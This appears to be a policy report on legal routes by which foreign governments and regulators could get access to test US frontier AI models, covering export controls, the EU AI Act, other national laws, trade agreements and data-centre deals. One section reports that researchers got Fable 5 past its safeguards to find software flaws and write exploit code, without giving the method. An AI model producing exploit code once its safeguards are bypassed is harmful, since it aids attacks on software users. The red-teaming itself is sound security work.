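BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company may need a licence to export technology from the United States, to move it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new holder within the same foreign country.

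Showing technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a British analyst from AISI flew to San Francisco to study the internals of a controlled model at the developer's office, the developer could need the same permission as if it had sent the technology to London.

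BIS usually controls items by putting them on a published list. It can also write privately to one company to require a licence for a particular product. These "is informed" letters take effect at once. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Allied diplomats may therefore find that their usual contacts at the State Department had no part in the decision.

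### Sending weights and using a model online

Model weights fit this law best, because whoever receives a copy has the working model. Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The law is much less clear about a customer who sends a question to a developer's server and reads the answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of hosted software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

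One argument for treating online use of a model as an export is that users might train an imitation on its answers. But BIS has said that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Harvard Law Review adds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a hacking tool. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not reliably separate them from harmless ones.

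A BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, does not settle the question. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the agency's older position on remote use but does not end it.

The US claim to control a foreign government's testing probably grows stronger as the test requires deeper access to the model. BIS has a weak claim over black-box questions sent from London, a better one over white-box sessions that reveal a model's internals, and a strong one over a copy of the weights. Washington can therefore most easily block the kind of access from which a foreign tester would learn the most.

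### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control model weights through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added an entry to the export control list, 4E091, which covered only the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It treated 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Australia, more favourably than the rest of the world.

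In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed the entry for model weights, along with several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without that entry, there is also no published exception to it for allies.

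### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

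On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, and kept its older models running.

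The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

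Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and said that CAISI is the body that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's own test results give little support to the claim that Fable 5 was unusually easy to misuse.

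Lutnick relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act also requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice when it identifies such technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

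He also cited a regulation on exports that could end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that worry. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in every country.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. An order's doubtful legal basis therefore gives outside governments little protection, because a developer may comply within hours and a court may take months to rule.

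### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Anthropic could now release the model to more than 100 US companies, government agencies and other institutions. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, to users the government had approved.

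Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick's letter attributes to the company: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for that decision and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

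Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help test them. Some of this continued existing work, but the episode still ended with a promise of more testing by the US government before release.

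### What the order showed about allies' position

AISI's early access to Fable 5 did not exempt Britain from the licence requirement, which applied to every destination and had no stated exception for allied governments. The partial release on 26 June allowed a British citizen working for one of the approved American companies to use Mythos 5, but a British official in London still needed a licence.

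European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France days after the first letter. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. It concludes that allied users can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

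Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts support this view of Washington's motives, since a reported flaw in one company's product prompted the order and Americans lost the models too. But the way access returned is less reassuring, because approved American organisations got it back before Anthropic's international partners. Allies had no agreed priority in regaining access, and they would be in the same position if Washington used the power again, even for a good reason.

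### An exemption for named institutes

The letter of 26 June is the closest precedent for a licensing route. The department assessed the risk that Mythos 5 would reach the wrong hands, named the organisations it trusted, and exempted them. It could exempt AISI or Japan's institute in the same way, probably without a new law. So far, an exemption for allied safety institutes is only an idea.

The regulations already contain an exception for some exports to the agencies of cooperating governments, but almost none of the usual exceptions apply under the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick used. A useful exemption would therefore have to state that it also applies when BIS restricts a model by letter.

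Washington would gain an early second opinion from testers such as AISI, which has already found serious weaknesses in American models. An exemption would also save time, because a 1995 executive order gives agencies up to 90 days to decide on an ordinary export licence. If every foreign test needed its own licence, many models would be on sale before agencies granted it.

In return, the department would probably want vetted staff, a secure test site, prompt reports of any breach and a ban on passing the model to others. The exemption would also have to cover staff from third countries, as the June letter did for the approved organisations. Otherwise an institute that recruits internationally could not let some of its experts see the model.

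Such an exemption would remove a legal barrier without obliging the developer to share anything. It could also disappear quickly, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw a letter at will and can change even its published regulations without prior notice and comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). An act of Congress would last longer but be much harder to get.

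### A licence that requires a test

The United States could instead make testing a condition of an export licence, though no such licence currently exists. A developer that wanted to supply a new model to Japan, for example, would first have to let Japan's institute test it. Unlike an exemption, this would put a duty on the developer.

BIS can attach conditions to licences, and the Trump administration has been willing to set them for reasons other than security. It announced that sales of certain advanced chips to approved customers in China would involve a 25% payment to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A testing condition would be easier to justify on security grounds, because the test could show whether the model was safe to export.

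Developers do not currently need a licence to offer most models to customers in allied countries, so Washington would first have to create a new requirement. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. If courts decided that online use is not an export, Congress would also have to extend the agency's powers. Outside governments would be asking for a licensing barrier in the hope that it would come with a right to test models. If licences came late, their citizens would lose access to models they can buy freely today.

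The United States would gain extra testing that other governments pay for, and might persuade some of them to accept American controls rather than turn to Chinese models. It could insist that tests run on American servers and that institutes report serious flaws to CAISI first.

One weakness of a Japanese licence is that it would only require testing before the launch in Japan, by which time the model could already be on sale in the United States. Japan's institute could still ask for better safeguards for Japanese users, but criminals elsewhere could already be using the model against Japanese companies.

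### A place inside the US control perimeter

Merchant proposes a broader arrangement for Australia, modelled on AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. Under AUKUS, the US government certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for licence-free defence trade. Australia and the United States have agreed to develop a technology deal, and Merchant wants it to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models on the same basis.

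The defence exemption rests on arms-export law, which the State Department administers, while frontier models fall under BIS's separate rules for commercial technology. BIS relaxed those rules for Australia and Britain in 2024 but kept its controls on particular end uses. Lutnick used one of those controls in June 2026, and his letter cut off both countries despite their AUKUS membership. A similar agreement for AI would help only if it also limited company-specific letters, or at least guaranteed members notice and consultation.

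The United States would gain partners that enforce similar rules, so a model sent to Australia would be about as well protected as one in California. It would also have stronger grounds to ask those partners to help stop leaks to China.

Australia had to tighten its law to qualify for the AUKUS exemption. Since 2024 it has restricted the supply of controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia as well as abroad. If similar rules covered AI models, an Australian institute might need a permit before discussing detailed findings with colleagues from Singapore. Britain might accept such terms, but they would be a serious drawback for a government that wants to work with many countries. For most outside governments, an exemption for one named institute is more realistic because it does not require them to change their whole export-control system.

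Merchant mainly wants Australia to be able to use the same models as the United States. Membership of the perimeter would only remove the need for a licence, so developers would have to promise separately to allow evaluation before release.

### Access conditions in other countries' export licences

Governments outside the United States and China also issue export licences. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. This may give the Dutch and Japanese governments bargaining power, but whether their laws would let them make a licence conditional on access to AI models is a separate question.

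Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, national authorities must consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the item's intended use and the risk of diversion when licensing exports. A member state can control items that are not on the EU list only for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government decides on ASML's licences, so the European Commission could not impose an access condition by itself. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act ties security licences to maintaining international peace and security.

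A government could argue that testing serves these purposes, because developers use chips made with its machines to train models that could attack its hospitals. "Security policy" is broad enough to make that a serious argument. However, ASML would apply for the licence and a chipmaker such as TSMC in Taiwan would receive the machine, and neither has a frontier model to offer. The chips may then pass through Nvidia and a cloud company before Anthropic or OpenAI uses them.

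The United States claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, so its law can apply along such chains. The EU regulation has no equivalent. If the Dutch government asked TSMC to guarantee access to Claude, TSMC could not comply, and a court might find the condition disproportionate. EU governments could rarely attach conditions to shipments to the United States either, because a general EU authorisation covers most listed dual-use exports there, so they need no individual licence.

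World trade law is another obstacle because it prohibits most export restrictions, with an exception for essential security interests. A government can invoke that exception fairly easily to keep a machine away from a hostile army, but it would find this harder if it were withholding the machine from a friendly country to get access to another company's product.

Britain has a more direct link to one developer, because Google DeepMind works in London. The Export Control Act 2002 covers transfers of technology and allows controls to protect national security. Ministers could in theory require a licence before the company sent the weights of a dangerous model from London to California, and would have good reason to examine the model before granting one. Unlike ASML, Google DeepMind could give them access to the model. But Google could keep the weights on American servers or move the research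 abroad, and Britain could lose jobs and the voluntary access it already has.

A parliament could write a new export law partly to gain access to AI models. If it were willing to do that, it could more simply require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in its own market.

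## Laws that let a government demand access

A foreign government has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can decide what companies may sell to its own citizens. Carmakers from all over the world submit new car models for approval before selling them in Europe, and a law on AI could work the same way. The legislature would define which AI models need a test, ban their sale until a named body had tested them, and set a deadline so that the tester could not delay a launch indefinitely. It would also want developers to appoint a legal representative in the country to receive the regulator's demands.

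A legislature can instead let companies sell a model first and give a regulator the power to inspect it afterwards. This doesn't delay developers, and the regulator can concentrate on the models that worry it, but it gets its findings only after launch. The European Union's AI Act, which goes further than the law of any other government outside the United States and China, relies mainly on inspection after sale.

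### Which developers the AI Act covers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this rule remains after the July 2026 amendments. Providers based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

The EU AI Act requires every provider to document its models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that they will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and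 Meta won't sign code of practice*.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

### How the Commission can examine a model

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those fail, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the developer had to prepare, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.

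Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The office may do this if the information from Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. That wording suggests the office need not wait for an alert. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

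The Act mentions access through an online interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, also lets the Commission ask for the model weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission could use this requirement to demand a version with the safeguards off.

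The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record the test, as far as confidentiality requires. This lets the tester keep its questions secret from the developer, who can usually see them in a voluntary test. However, the developer also loses one way of noticing that somebody is copying the model.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation for it. Before doing so, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because much of the relevant experience comes from working with developers. METR, for example, helps the AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control and tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, according to Schwab and colleagues.

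### Penalties and first use

A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for refusing access, but the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page applies the 3% ceiling to this offence too. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

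The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission take interim measures to keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

A fine would probably take much longer. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the company can then go to court. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X under that law in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025, a delay long enough for a frontier model to become obsolete.

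The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cyber security, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

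None of these steps was a compulsory evaluation, and no public report shows that the Commission has ordered one. Companies offered ENISA the models it tested in 2026. Limited staffing may be one reason for the Commission's caution. Christoph wrote in May that the unit supervising models with systemic risk was small, and cited a report recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

### Whether the Commission can test a model before it goes on sale

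The European Commission probably cannot evaluate a new model that nobody in the EU can use yet, although Stan (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it could evaluate models before release.

Under Article 2(8), reproduced by ETO Agora, the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A recital, or explanatory note, on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the same exclusion to research aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

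The argument that the Commission can demand access before release starts from developers' duties. Developers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which Freshfields explains begins, under the Commission's guidelines, at the start of the first large training run. They must also tell the Commission about a model while they are still building it. But these duties do not by themselves give the Commission a right to inspect the model. The provisions are consistent if the Commission waits until the model is on the market and then checks what the developer did beforehand.

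The Commission could still have grounds to test some models before their public release. Under the Act, supplying a market includes giving a product away in the course of business. If Anthropic gave a new model to one French bank for commercial use, it would probably have placed the model on the EU market. The AI Office could then ask for access before the public release.

Whether the EU AI Act covers a developer's internal use of a model is less certain. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act can apply when a company builds a model into a system for its own use in the EU. On that view, a developer whose engineers in Dublin worked with an unreleased model might already be covered. Apollo Research, the evaluation company where Pistillo works, reads Article 2(8) as exempting only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Pistillo accepts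 that the question is open. The argument would be weaker if the developer kept the model in California.

Under the guidelines, later development of a model by the same company is part of that model's lifecycle. If the original version is already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that it may examine an upgrade before release. The developer would answer that Article 2(8) protects unfinished work. No court has settled any of these points.

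The AI Act provides for one kind of test before sale, but only for certain products built on a model, not the model itself. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments made the AI Office responsible for assessing some AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

The Commission has no right to test a model before launch, but it still has some influence at that stage. A developer that expects an inspection the week after launch, and perhaps an order to withdraw the model, has a reason to accept an early test voluntarily. The strength of that reason will depend on whether the AI Office ever uses the power.

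### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice details how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has refused. Signatories must send the AI Office a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit risks. They must complete the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the EU market and submit it within five working days of completing it.

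They must also submit a report on the model itself by the time it goes on the market, with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. The Code's measures, which Pistillo quotes, also require companies to describe how they have used the model, including to develop or test other models, and to outline their plans for improving it over the next six months. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one on time.

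The AI Office may therefore get the report only on launch day, and it does not get the model. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, so the company still decides.

The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip the outside test only if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

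Under the Code, a national safety institute could offer to act as evaluator, but the company could choose a private firm instead. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually arrange outside assessments through private contracts and can influence their timing, scope and publication. RUSI says that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are wary of giving the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

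A developer can comply with the Act without signing the Code. But Christoph reports that the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more requests for information to companies that don't sign. The amendments of July 2026 also removed the Commission's power to make the Code binding on everyone.

### Laws in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have tried to impose binding rules on developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Five researchers looked for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded an absence where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

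The 101 documents studied contained 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves.

These counts measure how much governments have written, not how well the rules work. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, which may be where some governments deal with frontier models. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. A rule's legal status can also be misleading. A Japanese expert told them that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

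According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU "imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". This seems to contradict the study's own findings, which list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to model developers.

Article 30 of the Korean law, in force since January 2026, tells companies to make efforts to have "high-impact" AI verified and certified in advance. They only have to try, so the summary is right if "evaluation duty" means an obligation to carry out a test. But Article 32 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful AI systems and report the results to the science ministry. A company could hardly do that without some testing.

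Few models fall under Article 32, which covers only state-of-the-art models that pose a serious risk and were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The law can require a foreign company to appoint a representative in Korea and lets the ministry investigate suspected breaches. But the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has no right under the law to test a model before release. Korean law therefore imposes a binding duty to assess risk, which the study's summary obscures, but gives the government nothing close to the EU's power to demand access.

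### British proposals

Britain's AISI has the most experienced testers outside the United States, but it has no statutory powers. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime. None of the provisions places a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 UK election. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make these developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The government has not introduced that bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a separate bill that would have made companies open their AI systems to accredited auditors, but the government did not support it.

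In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham hopes to agree them through the proposed Manchester Compact. This approach avoids a dispute with Washington and might eventually cover more countries, but it leaves AISI dependent on the companies' goodwill for longer.

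A British law would have helped only partly when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI. Britain could have banned the sale of any model that AISI had not tested. The companies would then have had to choose between following the White House's request and selling in Britain, and Britain might have ended up with neither the test nor the model. A ban would have achieved nothing for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

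Legal powers could also make developers wary of AISI, as they are of the AI Office, and less open with it. Parliament could reduce this risk by separating testing from enforcement. AISI would have a legal right to test each new model on set terms, while another regulator would decide whether to fine a company that refused. Developers that already cooperate would have little to fear from such a law, and AISI would still have a legal right to test their models if they stopped cooperating.

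### How a developer can avoid a test

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a market's rules is not to release its model there. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its first release elsewhere, after the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which process images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the EU. Citizens may lose a useful product this way without being much safer from misuse of the model abroad.

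Large markets are harder for developers to abandon. If a country accounts for 2% of a developer's worldwide revenue and copies the EU's maximum fine of 3% of that revenue, the maximum fine would exceed a year's sales in that country, so the developer might prefer to leave. A small country could do better by joining others in a common rule or by accepting another government's test.

Developers can also keep a model for themselves. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. During such a period, a law tied to sales gives a foreign regulator no right to see the model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's position depends on the disputed arguments about use within its territory.

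A developer may also want to comply but be unable to. If the AI Office demanded a copy of the weights while the United States required an export licence for them, the company would have to break one government's law or persuade one of the governments to give way. Testing at the company's American offices might not solve the problem, because the deemed-export rule could apply there. The Commission could fine the company or ban the model, but neither would get the model tested. The Code of Practice already allows signatories to black out parts of their reports if national security law requires it.

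### Whether trade agreements protect model weights

Many trade agreements forbid governments from requiring companies to hand over source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling software. These rules are meant to protect trade secrets. A country that required every developer to submit its code before launch might breach these agreements, depending on their wording.

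Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, contains such a ban, which also covers algorithms "expressed in that source code". But regulators may demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian test of one named model could fit this exception. A rule that every developer must deposit its code before selling anything would be harder to defend, because it would not concern a specific case.

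The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, has a similar ban in Article 14.17, but it applies only to mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It lacks the USMCA's exception for inspections, although governments can still require changes to code to make it comply with their laws. Both agreements also allow measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security.

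The CPTPP's ban does not normally protect software owned by Anthropic or OpenAI, because the United States is not a member. It could protect Cohere's software in Japan, for example, because Cohere is Canadian. Japan's 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States contains a ban much like the USMCA's, including the exception for inspections.

Weights probably do not count as source code, because training produces them, whereas programmers write source code. The Commission's July regulation also lists access to source code and access to weights separately. Weights are closer to an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as "a defined sequence of steps", because they determine how a model turns an input into an answer. But the USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code.

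A developer could reply that a model's weights play the same role as an ordinary program's source code, because engineers need them to change how the model behaves. A trade dispute panel might find this persuasive, because the clauses exist to protect trade secrets. Neither agreement settles the question, because negotiators finished both before large language models became valuable.

A government can largely avoid problems with trade law by asking only for black-box testing, which reveals neither source code nor weights, even if the safeguards are off. Trade law is a serious concern mainly when a government wants white-box tests or its own copy of the model.

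### The inspection centre for Huawei equipment

Britain has tried linking inspection to market access. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, wanted to supply British networks, and the government worried that Huawei's equipment could help China spy on or disrupt them. In 2010 the company and the government agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. They could examine the company's source code, which few customers saw. In 2014 the government added an oversight board led by its cyber security officials.

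The arrangement lasted because Huawei wanted to sell to British networks, and it produced useful findings. In its 2018 and 2019 reports, the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. Inspectors had trouble confirming that the source code they examined matched the software running in the networks. They also found poor engineering that made the equipment vulnerable, although officials did not blame the flaws on Chinese state interference.

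The board reported in 2019 that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules to cut Huawei off from many chips, and British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in equipment built with replacement chips. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

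An AI tester would face some of the same problems. It would need to check that the model on sale was the one it had tested, and a developer can change a model on its own servers far more easily than a manufacturer can change a mast. It would also need the power to require repairs, which the Banbury inspectors lacked. But Britain was in a stronger position with Huawei than it is with American AI companies. Huawei was trying to overcome distrust, and its customers were a few British operators that had other suppliers and had to follow the government's orders. OpenAI has less distrust to overcome, and if the government banned its models, British users might still reach them through a foreign service.

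The Huawei case supports making inspection a condition of market entry when the seller badly wants the market and the government is willing to keep the seller out. It also shows that a foreign government's export rules can make years of inspection much less useful within weeks.

### Whether the EU's rules spread

Other countries might benefit from the AI Act without passing their own laws. Companies often apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels effect. Many companies applied the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, worldwide after rebuilding their systems to comply with it.

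Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere but give risk assessments and other documents only to European regulators and customers. Christoph argues that producing those documents costs little compared with building the model, so the company saves nothing by providing them in other countries too.

They also cite Iradukunda's earlier opposing argument that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Training a separate model for each market would be expensive, so signatories may end up meeting the Code's standards everywhere.

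Each argument can be right about a different part of the rules. If an EU evaluation leads a developer to retrain a model so that it no longer helps with a certain attack, users in Kenya will probably get the safer version too. If the developer adds a filter instead, it could turn the filter on only in Europe. The reports that signatories send to the AI Office can stay confidential, and the Act gives the Kenyan government no right to read them or to run its own test.

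The part of the Act that matters most for access is its category of general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other jurisdictions had adopted it by name. Korea chose its own threshold and much smaller fines. Chile's government drew closely on the Act for its bill, but two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect the bill to advance in its present form. So far, the EU's rules seem more likely to make models safer for people in other countries than to help those countries' governments examine them.

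## Data-centre deals

American AI companies want electricity and land faster than some parts of the United States can supply them. Merchant reports that connecting a new data centre to the grid in Virginia takes four to seven years. A country that can offer a developer a site sooner could ask to test the developer's models in return. Governments that have agreed to host data centres have mostly asked for investment, chips and computing capacity instead.

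### What a host controls

The host government decides whether a company may build a data centre, how much tax the company pays and, through its regulators, how soon the site gets power. Its police can enter the building and its courts can hear disputes about it. But these powers give the government little control over the computing done inside.

American companies design most of the chips, and the US government can restrict the supply of replacements. An American cloud company usually runs the software that manages the machines. The developer controls the model and can remove it from the servers remotely. Merchant cites NEXTDC, an Australian company with a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI. NEXTDC owns the building, but OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's cloud.

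The law is a more promising tool than seizing the servers, which would probably leave officials with encrypted files they could not read. Shamir and Negele (2025) argue in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that chips in Europe partly come under European law even if a foreign company owns them. They accept that the United States might dispute this under its export rules.

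### Why training matters more than inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A developer normally copies a model to its inference sites when the model is ready to serve customers, so it reaches the host country at about the time of the launch. Training produces the model's weights on the training site's own machines, and the developer may spend months improving and testing the model before anyone outside the company uses it. A country therefore normally has an unreleased model within its borders only if it hosts training.

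However, developers also run unreleased models for their own research. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) groups this inference with training because it involves the same secrets. A developer could also load a finished model onto a foreign inference site a few weeks before launch, if it had a reason to.

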